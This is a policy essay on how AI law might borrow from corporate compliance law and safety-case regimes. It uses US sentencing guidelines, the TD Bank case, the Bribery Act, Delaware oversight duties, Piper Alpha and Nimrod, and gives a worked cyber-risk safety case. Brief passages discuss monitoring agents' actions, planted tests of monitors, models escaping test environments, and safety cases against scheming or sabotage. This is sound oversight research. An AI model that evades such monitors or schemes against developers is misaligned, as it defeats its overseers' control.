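Developers can reduce the amount they may have to spend on a safeguard by learning more about the risk. In the bottom row of the table, the safeguard saves $2 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 3 and a probability estimate that could be ten times too low, the developer may have to spend up to $60 million, so it must pay the $40 million that the safeguard costs. If better tests showed that the estimate was at most two times too low, the limit would fall to $12 million, and the developer could leave the safeguard out.

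## Listing required elements without creating a checklist: lessons from corporate compliance law

A duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable sets how much a developer must do, but it doesn't specify what a safety programme must contain. A list of required elements would help both developers and inspectors, but a company can satisfy a list with very little, as the one with the pathogen quiz did. Prosecutors and judges face the same problem in corporate crime cases. A company accused of bribery or money laundering often presents a compliance programme, meaning the policies, training, monitoring and staff that are supposed to stop its employees from breaking the law. The prosecutor or judge then has to decide whether the programme is real.

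### Seven elements and a purpose

In US federal courts, a convicted company can get a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) defines "effective". (This is the edition of 1 November 2025. The Commission usually issues a new one each November, so a lawyer should check for a later text.)

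The section starts with a purpose. The company must design, implement and enforce its programme so that it is "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct", and must promote a culture that encourages people to obey the law. The section then lists what this "minimally" requires:

1. standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime
2. a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior manager with overall responsibility, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board
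3. reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority
4. training for directors, managers and employees
5. monitoring and auditing, periodic evaluation of whether the programme works, and a way to report concerns without fear of retaliation
6. incentives to follow the programme, and discipline for people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them
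7. a reasonable response to any crime the company detects, including changes to the programme

The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust all seven elements to fit them. If its salespeople can set their own prices, for example, it needs procedures against price-fixing. Two companies could therefore need very different programmes, even though the same seven elements apply to all companies.

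A definition in the official commentary makes the list much harder to satisfy with paperwork. "Standards and procedures" means controls that are "reasonably capable of reducing the likelihood of criminal conduct", so a useless procedure does not count towards the first element. An AI law could easily do the same by defining an evaluation as a test reasonably capable of detecting the dangerous ability in question. Under that definition, the company with the pathogen quiz would not have carried out an evaluation.

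The commentary also names factors for judging what each element requires: industry practice and government standards, the company's size, and similar past misconduct. Failure to follow industry practice counts against a company, but the commentary does not make following it a complete defence. Repeated misconduct creates doubt about whether the company took reasonable steps.

Company size is the factor that suits frontier AI least, because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large developer's. Corporate compliance law lets a small company run a less formal programme with fewer resources, provided it shows the same commitment as a large one. Its managers can, for example, monitor staff by walking around the office. A drafter of an AI standard could let small developers keep simpler records but still require safeguards as strong as a large developer's.

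Judges set the fine range using a culpability score, which starts at 5 points and falls by 3 if the company had an effective programme. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments to the score, this lowers the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The company loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence, and usually also if a senior manager took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. It can keep the reduction despite a senior manager's involvement if the people who run the programme report directly to the board, the programme caught the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly reported it, and nobody who runs the programme was involved. A company can thus earn credit for a programme that detected wrongdoing by its own leaders, which would be valuable at an AI developer whose chief executive wants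 to release a model early.

A list this general goes out of date slowly. According to Jackson and Grilli, in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, the Commission comprehensively amended the guidelines for organisations only twice in the 26 years after they took effect in 1991. However, because the list is so general, it does not specify how much training or monitoring is enough.

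### Three questions for prosecutors

Many companies settle before trial, so the person who judges the programme is often a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024) sets out what to consider. This edition was still guiding assessments in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*. The Department says it uses no "rigid formula", but its prosecutors start from three questions.

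Prosecutors first ask whether the programme is well designed. They examine whether the company understood its own risks and fitted its policies and training to them. They rate a policy poorly if it could have been written for any company.

Prosecutors then ask whether the company applies the programme earnestly and in good faith, which the guidance equates with giving it enough resources and power to function. They look at the seniority and independence of compliance staff, whether those staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, and whether the company spends far more on technology for finding business than on technology for detecting misconduct. For a frontier developer, the equivalent evidence would be how much computing power its safety team gets and whether that team has ever delayed a release. If the team has approved thirty models without changing anything, the models may all have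 been safe, or the company may be ignoring the team.

The last question is whether the programme works in practice. Prosecutors look at how the company discovered the misconduct, whether it had tested its controls, and what it changed afterwards.

Prosecutors assess the programme as it stood at the time of the offence and again when they decide on charges, so a company benefits from repairing a bad programme after an offence. An AI law also needs to specify when a programme will be assessed, since one that was adequate when a model was released may be inadequate six months later.

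Because these questions have no pass mark, they are hard to game, but a company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough. It also generally cannot go to court to enforce a prosecutor's internal guidance.

In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced similar guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the nine-page memo requires no particular testing method or compliance structure. But the department warns that, for AI agents, "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law' do not by themselves establish effectiveness". Prosecutors may still credit a programme that failed to prevent misconduct, and timely detection of the misconduct can strongly support a finding that the programme was working.

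This test is substantive and already applies to frontier developers, but only where there may have been a crime. The memo states that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, and the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI. A company that lawfully releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards may never have to answer the three questions.

### TD Bank: a programme starved of money

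US law requires banks to have an anti-money-laundering programme that includes internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, training, and independent testing. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had elements of such a programme that "appeared adequate on paper", according to the Justice Department's announcement, republished by the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). On 10 October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper programme. The bank and its parent company agreed to a criminal fine and forfeiture totalling about $1.89 billion. Civil penalties brought the total to about $3 billion, according to the Associated Press.

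The cause was largely a budget rule that senior executives enforced and called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the bank's budget could not rise from one year to the next even as its profits and risks grew. The bank postponed or cancelled improvements to its monitoring. From at least 2014 until late 2022 it added no new scenarios (the patterns its software looked for), although it had launched new services such as the payment app Zelle. It also chose to leave all domestic electronic transfers and most cheques out of its automatic monitoring. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

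Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One made large cash deposits and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep them processing its transactions. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of ATM cards, which it used to withdraw money in Colombia.

TD Bank's internal auditors and federal regulators repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring, but the monitoring barely changed. An inspector using a checklist could have correctly ticked "independent testing". But the seventh element of the sentencing guidelines requires a company to respond reasonably to what it finds out, and the bank did not. A frontier AI law that requires outside evaluation should therefore also require the developer to act on the findings or record why it did not.

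The 92% is the most revealing number in the case. For every dollar that the three networks are known to have moved, the bank left about $27,000 unmonitored. Nobody can know how much more laundering went through those unmonitored transactions, and anyone who judged the programme by the amount already discovered might have thought it excellent. A regulator could ask an AI developer for a comparable figure, such as the share of its agents' actions, including those inside the company, that its monitoring system examines. The developer could calculate that share without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

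The case is also a warning about regulators, who had the power to examine the bank and knew about its weaknesses for years before anyone imposed a penalty large enough to matter. The bank regulator has since capped the assets of TD's US banks at $434 billion. According to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*, it can make the banks shrink by up to 7% for each year they fail to comply. A similar cap in 2016 might have convinced TD that the flat budget would cost more than it saved.

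### "Adequate" and "reasonable" procedures in Britain

A good compliance programme reduces the fine in US sentencing, but in Britain it can be a complete defence. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company intended this. The company's only defence is to prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery, a phrase the act does not define, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2018) notes.

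The Ministry of Justice published guidance built on six principles:

- procedures in proportion to the company's risk and size
- commitment from its top managers
- risk assessment
- due diligence on the people who act for it
- communication, including training
- monitoring and review

The ministry wanted companies to apply these flexibly, so a small local firm would not need the same procedures as a multinational. According to CMS's *The jury is out on compliance*, Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment contractor with about 30 staff in one open-plan room, was the first company to test that in a contested trial.

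Skansen won two contracts worth £6 million in 2013. Its managing director paid £10,000 in bribes to a project manager at the client's property adviser, and a further £29,000 was due. According to Freeths' *Corporate Update* (2018), the money went to a separate company that had done no work for Skansen, and Skansen's management board approved the invoices. A new chief executive became suspicious of the £29,000, and it was never paid. Skansen investigated and reported the bribery to the authorities.

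Skansen told the jury that a business of its size needed no elaborate system. It had general policies on honesty, contracts that prohibited bribery, and financial controls that required several people to approve a payment. The prosecution replied that the company had no specific anti-bribery policy, had not trained its staff and had put nobody in charge of compliance. The jury convicted Skansen in February 2018.

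The verdict is less useful as guidance than its fame suggests, because juries give no reasons. The jurors may have thought Skansen needed a written policy, or that the invoice control was worthless if the board approved bills for work nobody had done. Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) concludes that the case leaves open most questions about when the defence could succeed. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that the case is a precedent for anything. They point out that senior employees had paid the bribes and that new managers had uncovered and reported them. The company was dormant by the time of the trial and had no money for a fine, so the judge imposed no punishment. A legislature that wants decisions on adequacy to guide other developers should assign those decisions to someone who has to publish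 reasons.

Read literally, the word "adequate" could also make the defence useless. A company needs the defence only when someone has paid a bribe, and a prosecutor could argue that the procedures were inadequate simply because they did not prevent it. A House of Lords committee heard this objection when it reviewed the act, and reported in 2019 that "adequate" should mean no more than reasonable in all the circumstances. It preferred to clarify this in guidance rather than amend the act.

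Parliament chose "reasonable" rather than "adequate" for its next major offence of this kind. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud meant to benefit them. Since the offence took effect on 1 September 2025, a company has had a defence if it had the procedures that it was reasonable to expect in all the circumstances, or if it was not reasonable to expect any. The government's guidance uses much the same six principles. If the committee is right, the two defences differ little in substance, and no reported appeal seems to have established otherwise.

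The choice of word could matter more in an AI law. A developer would argue that "adequate" means barely sufficient, while a claimant would argue that any catastrophe proves inadequacy. The US guidelines avoid the second reading by stating that a failure to prevent an offence does not necessarily mean the programme was ineffective. A frontier AI law needs to say this too, but it also needs to say that the absence of a catastrophe does not show that a programme is adequate, because catastrophes are too rare to expose bad programmes in the way that bribery and money laundering expose some of them.

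### What directors must do under Delaware law

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. This duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that it illegally paid doctors to refer patients. The judge, Chancellor Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting problems to them. But only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable, and he described such a claim as possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

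*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed how low the standard is. AmSouth, another bank with poor controls on money laundering, had paid $50 million in penalties. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it, and in either case knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors had a compliance department, training and regular reports. Although the system failed, the claim against the directors was unsuccessful because they had not acted in bad faith.

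There are good reasons for this. Directors could have to pay damages personally, and if judges used hindsight to find every oversight failure negligent, sensible people would refuse to serve. But a test of good faith cannot serve as an adequacy standard. Suppose the board of the company with the pathogen quiz receives the score for every new model, discusses it and records the discussion in its minutes. The directors have a reporting system and pay attention to it, even though the quiz is useless.

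*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty somewhat more demanding. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company's directors pointed to its manuals, inspections and dealings with food regulators, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that these did not show any effort by the board itself. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, yet according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no process that required managers to pass on warnings. The court allowed the claim to go ahead. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim by Boeing shareholders after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They had adequately alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for monitoring it. Both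 courts ruled only on what shareholders had alleged. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

An AI law could apply the idea of mission-critical risk by requiring safety staff to report to the board on a fixed schedule, including about failed tests and near misses, without executives editing the reports first. This would cost little and make it hard for directors to claim that they had not been told about safety problems.

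The influence also runs the other way. Delaware courts have been far more willing to apply this duty to breaches of the law than to ordinary business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over the cyberattack on SolarWinds, partly because the complaint did not allege that the company had broken any law by having weak security. If a statute required an adequate safety programme, directors who consciously ignored a weak one would be ignoring a legal duty, and shareholders would have a stronger claim. (A lawyer should check these Delaware holdings, and the Lords committee's conclusion, in the original texts before citing them.)

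### Whether these tests produce paper programmes

Krawiec's criticism of cosmetic compliance applies directly to this body of law, and Edelman's research suggests why judges might accept a programme that exists mainly on paper. William Laufer objected to the incentives, arguing in 1999 that a company which has bought enough compliance to protect itself from prosecution may take less care to prevent crime, much as an insured driver may drive less carefully.

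In 2018, Hui Chen, who had advised the Justice Department's prosecutors on compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School made a more practical objection. They argued that companies measure the wrong things. A company will report that 98% of its staff completed a training course, but this does not show whether anyone learned anything or behaved differently. Frontier developers have similar figures, such as hours of adversarial testing or the number of evaluations run, and both can rise while the tests remain poor.

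In reply, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's thirty-year review (2022) endorses the view that the guidelines "catalyzed vigorous efforts by companies to promote ethical performance". The Commission also amended the guidelines in 2004, creating the present section and tightening the criteria a company must meet to earn the reduction (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight*, 2004). But the Commission was reviewing its own work, and companies can make vigorous efforts without reducing crime.

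The rarity of the reduction is better evidence that judges do not grant it easily. By the Commission's count, only 11 of 4,946 organisations sentenced over about thirty years received it, though anyone relying on that figure should confirm it in the 2022 review. The reduction is probably so rare because prosecutors often decline to charge a company with a good programme, or settle with it, so the company never reaches a sentencing judge. Critics could argue that such a rare reward can hardly motivate anyone, but a good programme can also help a company avoid being charged or sentenced. Because the figure covers only sentenced organisations, it is weak evidence of how many companies satisfied a prosecutor with a programme that existed only on paper.

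Neither side has a good measure of the crimes that these programmes prevented. The critics are probably right that any published list of elements will lead some companies to produce documents that match it. The TD Bank case shows that investigators can expose such a programme once they have data on how it operated, but that they may do so ten years too late. A drafter should therefore require that data from the start.

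### A pattern for drafting

The sentencing guidelines and the prosecutors' questions together suggest a four-part structure. The last column of the table illustrates how an AI law might use it.

| Part | In US compliance law | Possible duty for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A programme "generally effective" at preventing and detecting crime | Reduce catastrophic risk so far as is reasonably practicable |
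| Required elements | Seven, as a minimum | At least risk assessment, evaluations, safeguards, weight security, board oversight, protected internal reporting, and response to findings |
| Factors for judging them | Industry practice, size, similar misconduct | What the model can do, safeguards available elsewhere, earlier incidents, uncertainty in the test results |
| Proof of operation | Audits, evaluation of effectiveness, changes after a failure | Records of what each safeguard covered and caught, and which decisions changed as a result |

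The purpose must take priority over the elements, so the law should count an element only if it is reasonably capable of serving that purpose. The law should also make clear, as the guidelines do with the word "minimally", that having every element may still not be enough. Otherwise a court could treat the second row as the whole duty.

Developer X, which wrote one paragraph on each topic, would have to produce records of its "appropriate" testing. If the tests are good, X should be able to do this easily, and its thin document would matter less. The company with the pathogen quiz has excellent records, but they describe a test that could not detect the danger, so it fails on the required elements.

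Proof of operation needs the most careful drafting because companies will learn to produce whatever number the law specifies. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring covers 90% of its agents' actions. An assessor secretly plants 1,000 dangerous actions evenly among the ordinary ones. The monitoring examines 900 of them and recognises half of those as dangerous, so it misses 550 of the 1,000 even though the 90% figure is accurate. The developer could even raise coverage to 100% with a cheaper system that examines every action but recognises almost none of the dangerous ones.

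A law could avoid this by requiring evidence that a safeguard works and letting the assessor choose how to measure it, and change the measure when companies start to aim for it. Planted tests also partly make up for the rarity of catastrophes. Prosecutors usually begin with a crime that the compliance programme failed to prevent, and can trace how it happened. A frontier developer's assessor has to create comparable failures safely, or study near misses, before a real catastrophe happens.

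## Making the developer prove its case: safety cases

An assessor can use planted tests to measure how many dangerous actions a developer's monitoring catches. Someone still has to explain why that result, with everything else known about the model, means the risk is low enough. Under a safety case regime, that is the developer's job. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries relied on such arguments long before anyone proposed them for AI.

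### The parts of a safety case

The owner of a footbridge could make a very small safety case:

- Claim: the bridge is safe for up to 200 pedestrians at a time.
- Evidence: engineers loaded it with the weight of 300 people, then inspected the steel and found no damage.
- Argument: a bridge that carries half as much again without damage can carry 200 people.
- Assumption: people walk normally and don't all jump in time with one another.
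- Conditions under which the claim lapses: a flood moves the foundations, or the owner lets vehicles use the bridge.

Authors most often leave out the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, observed that they tend to pile up evidence without explaining how it supports the claim. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which guides the operators of British military aircraft, adopts his view that evidence without an argument is unexplained and an argument without evidence is unfounded. Kelly also held that arguing that a system is safe requires specifying how people will use it. For example, the load test would not help an owner who wants to drive lorries over the bridge.

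A safety case suits an adequacy standard because the developer chooses the method but has to justify the result. The Military Aviation Authority prescribes no technique and deliberately provides no template, so that authors can't fill one in without thinking. It compares a safety case to a case in court, except that the system is not presumed innocent. The company with the pathogen quiz could still use it, but would have to explain why a score of 84 means a novice couldn't get serious help from the model. If the law used the British test, the company would also have to show that the burden of any further safeguard would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

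A regulator that accepts or rejects a safety case before release also removes one disadvantage of a standard. Kaplow worried that people comply less when a court decides what the law required only after they have acted. A developer whose case is accepted knows before release that the regulator considers the standard met for that model and that use.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report on 12 November 1990. The government accepted all 106 of its recommendations, according to Barrell (1992). Cullen wanted a single offshore safety regulator inside HSE, with specialist inspectors. He also wanted every operator to write a safety case and submit it to that regulator.

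Cullen saw a safety case first as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He also expected it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* put this into law from 31 May 1993. An operator needed an accepted safety case to run an installation. It needed another to decommission a fixed installation, and had to send that case to HSE at least six months beforehand. Existing installations had until 30 November 1995 to comply.

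According to HSE's enforcement guidance on the later version of these rules, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, operating without an accepted case is an offence, but submitting a late or incomplete one is not. The operator still bears the risk of delay. Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, warned in Oil & Gas Journal's *DEADLINES SET FOR NEW U.K. OFFSHORE SAFETY RULES* that if a company submitted late, HSE might not finish its assessment before the deadline, and the installation would then have to stop operating. An AI law could put the same risk on developers by making acceptance a condition of release, which would give them a reason to submit a clear case early.

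The regulator also needs enough staff. HSE received well over 200 cases, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY*, and had two years to assess them, so it had to finish more than eight a month. A frontier AI regulator would receive fewer cases but might have only weeks for each, because developers replace their models quickly.

Some evidence suggests that the offshore regime worked. In an interim evaluation based on five studies, two of its own and three by outside organisations, the Health and Safety Executive (1995) found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. It put the cost up to the end of 1995 at £1.2–1.4 billion. Baily (1996) reported that more than 70% of surveyed workers felt more confident about safety, and that writing the safety cases had exposed risks and gaps in knowledge that operators had not recognised.

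But HSE was evaluating its own regulations, and Baily worked there. The evaluation was also published in the year the transition ended, far too early to count disasters as rare as Piper Alpha, and workers can feel safer even when they aren't. Every British installation came under the new regime, so there was no comparison group like Bennear's factories in states without planning laws, and operators would probably have made some improvements after Piper Alpha anyway. Baily's point about unrecognised risks is probably the most useful for AI, because the benefit comes from writing the case and does not depend on proving that accidents fell.

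### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage the crew could not reach. Modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had added to a design flaw from about 1969.

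A safety case completed the year before should have found the problem. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes several of its errors about the area where the fire started:

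- Its authors relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist there.
- They wrote that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. In fact, crews used it throughout flight to supply extra air conditioning.
- They assumed that insulation protected the pipe, although some sections had gaps and others had no insulation at all.
- They estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight.

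The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon, but operators at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original safety case existed.

Much of the analysis was also unfinished. In the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". (The Military Aviation Authority gives the second figure as "over 30%".) The two groups overlap, since the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both, so at least 40% and at most about 70% of the hazards were unfinished.

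Three organisations had a chance to notice this. BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The Ministry of Defence team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed the fatal hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had no reason to look hard for danger, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption because its last five models caused no catastrophe, even though the next one may be able to do things they couldn't.

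### What the review changed

Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases. He concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230, so his remedies were meant to make people think while writing one. He described them in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013):

1. Rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors look for dangers instead of assuming safety.
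2. Make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".
3. Put military airworthiness under an independent authority.
4. Simplify rules and make clear which person is responsible for what.
5. Build a culture in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you prove it?"

The second remedy addressed outsourcing, among other problems. The Ministry of Defence had paid outside companies to do its thinking, and the full Nimrod case was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. At a frontier developer, the engineers who train and monitor a model should therefore write its safety case and use it in their daily work. Consultants can help draft it, but they are unlikely to know, for example, that a filter fails whenever the servers restart.

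The government accepted nearly all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and created the Military Aviation Authority. Other regulators also drew on the review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees Britain's civil nuclear sites, summarises the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

The name "Risk Case" was meant to counter a weakness that critics see in safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known of these critics. She has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. A new name may not change that habit much. A law could go further and require every case to include the best argument the developer's own staff can make that the model is unsafe, along with a reply to it.

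Two of Kelly's warnings, which Haddon-Cave endorsed, also apply to AI. The first concerns the "apologetic safety case", whose writers start after the design is final and can only excuse whatever they find. A developer that begins its case only after training a model and announcing a release date is in that position. The second is that a regime fails if the people who write safety cases are skilled and the people who review them are not.

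A safety case gives reviewers something to assess for adequacy, but they can still check only for compliance. A former railway inspector told one of Lord Cullen's later inquiries that auditors followed paper trails to check compliance with the accepted safety case, and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

### From templates to company promises

Most early work on AI safety cases dates from 2024. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, that it would not cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Other researchers addressed particular risks. Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, and Mikita Balesni and colleagues outlined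 how to argue that a model is not secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share, which is known as scheming.

No frontier company had published a full safety case by January 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, noted that company frameworks already depended on an argument they did not spell out. When a company releases a model because it scored below a threshold, it is claiming that the model cannot do serious harm, and a safety case would require the company to defend that claim.

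Developers have since moved closer to doing so. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a requirement to its framework that an internal body judge a model's safety case adequate before general release if the model had reached a critical threshold. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work was very low. The model reports that signatories of the EU code of practice send to the AI Office are also much like safety cases.

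OpenAI's September 2026 statement on safety cases concerned training runs. This extension is important because a case covering only public release would not have helped against the Hugging Face attack in July. In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

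A safety case for a training run is harder to write than one for a finished model, because the model changes during the run. If engineers show in the first week that the model can't escape its test environment, that evidence may be out of date by the fourth. The case therefore needs conditions under which it lapses, such as a fixed amount of further training or a sudden rise in test scores. British military projects offer a precedent, with separate reports for different stages, including one to show that planned trials can go ahead safely.

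OpenAI's requirement for safety cases is still self-imposed. If OpenAI alone decides which cases pass, it can also lower the standard when a rival is about to release a better model.

### A worked example

Suppose Developer X wants to release a small model and claims that the model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. X's model is much weaker than OpenAI's Astra, for which OpenAI could hardly make this claim. X's case broadly follows the template by Goemans and colleagues, in which a developer identifies possible attacks, turns them into test tasks and uses the results to support its claim.

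| Part | Developer X's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone with basic computer skills could not use the model to break into a company network that they couldn't have broken into without it. |
| Argument | An attacker must find a weakness, exploit it and spread to other machines. A model that fails at realistic versions of these steps would be little help. |
| Evidence from tests | The model solved none of 40 practice tasks. |
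| Evidence from a trial | 15 volunteers attacked a practice network with a search engine, and 2 succeeded. Another 15 also had the model, and 4 succeeded. |
| Assumptions | The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would. Nobody has stolen the weights. |
| The claim lapses if | X adds tools or further training, new outside software improves the model's scores, someone steals the weights, or six months pass. |

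A sceptical reader should question the test result first, because X's argument depends on it and careless testing would make it look better. The reader asks how hard the testers tried and learns that they gave the model one attempt at each task and no way to run the code it wrote. An attacker could let the model run its code, read the error messages and try again hundreds of times.

The result is weak even if the testing was fair. If all 40 tasks are equally hard, no successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, but a score of zero still supports much less than X claims.

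The trial has a different weakness, its small size. Twice as many volunteers succeeded with the model as without it. X correctly reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but a trial with 15 people in each group would usually miss an effect of that size.

The reviewer therefore asks X to repeat the tests, giving the model 100 attempts per task and the ability to run code. If the model then solves six of the tasks, X can no longer claim that the model is unable to help. X could argue instead that its filters would block such requests, but it would need evidence from skilled people who had tried to get past them. Or X could release the model without the ability to run code, if the model still failed the tasks that way.

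### When no developer can make a strong case

Many AI researchers doubt that any developer can make a high-confidence safety case for a very capable model. Pistillo describes current AI safety cases as "best-guess" arguments compared with those in aviation or nuclear power, and notes that some researchers don't think they should be called safety cases. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who estimates that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance cases. Greenblatt also thinks companies that fail to do so are unlikely to stop scaling up their models.

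A rough calculation shows how sure a reviewer would need to be. Suppose the reviewer finds an argument convincing but thinks there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious unnoticed mistake. If such a mistake would mean a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is at least 0.5% a year. That is 25 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. To bring the risk down to that limit, the reviewer would have to be 99.8% sure that the argument was sound, and it is hard to be that sure about how a new model will behave.

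One reply is that a failed case gives a regulator the information it needs. When X's claim failed, the regulator learned which ability was dangerous, what the first tests had missed and which restriction might make release acceptable. It would have learned none of this from a one-paragraph promise of "appropriate" testing. Offshore operators found unrecognised risks in the same way. Pistillo similarly argues that a clear safety argument would help to justify and improve a company's framework even if it did not provide full confidence.

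The Nimrod case is a serious problem for this reply. BAE Systems' reports recorded that the fatal hazard was open and unclassified, but the people who should have acted on this did not read the reports. A failed case helps only if someone reads it and has to act on it. The law should therefore specify in advance what happens when a case fails. The Ministry of Defence's own safety procedure does this in a section on what to do if the case concludes that a system is not safe enough. For AI, the default could be no release, with a narrower release allowed if the developer can make a good case for it.

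Developers would then have a stronger reason to hide weaknesses, as BAE Systems did. A regulator can reduce that incentive by discussing gaps that developers admit and treating concealed ones as violations. HSE's transition period gave it time to agree improvements with operators before accepting a case, so an operator that admitted a problem could fix it and keep operating.

Greenblatt's point that companies are unlikely to stop is a good objection to voluntary safety cases. It is less persuasive against a law that requires an accepted safety case before release, although a government might not enforce such a law against its leading companies. If every case for the most capable models failed, regulators would face great pressure to accept weak ones, and acceptance would soon be poor evidence that a model is safe.

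A legislature could avoid this by phasing in the duty. Developers can already make fairly strong cases in some areas, such as protection against common methods of stealing model weights, so the law could require an accepted case there first. For risks such as loss of control, where strong evidence may not exist yet, the law could require a case that states how confident the developer is and why. Officials would still have to decide whether to allow the model's release at that level of confidence, but they would have to admit that it had not been proved safe and that they were accepting a risk.

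## Assessing a programme: who judges, on what evidence

A safety case covers one model in one setting. An assessor judging the adequacy of a developer's whole safety programme also has to find out whether the developer tests its other models as carefully, and whether it acts on the results. A set procedure helps, because an assessor without one is likely to spend the visit reading whatever the developer has prepared.

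### A procedure in eight steps

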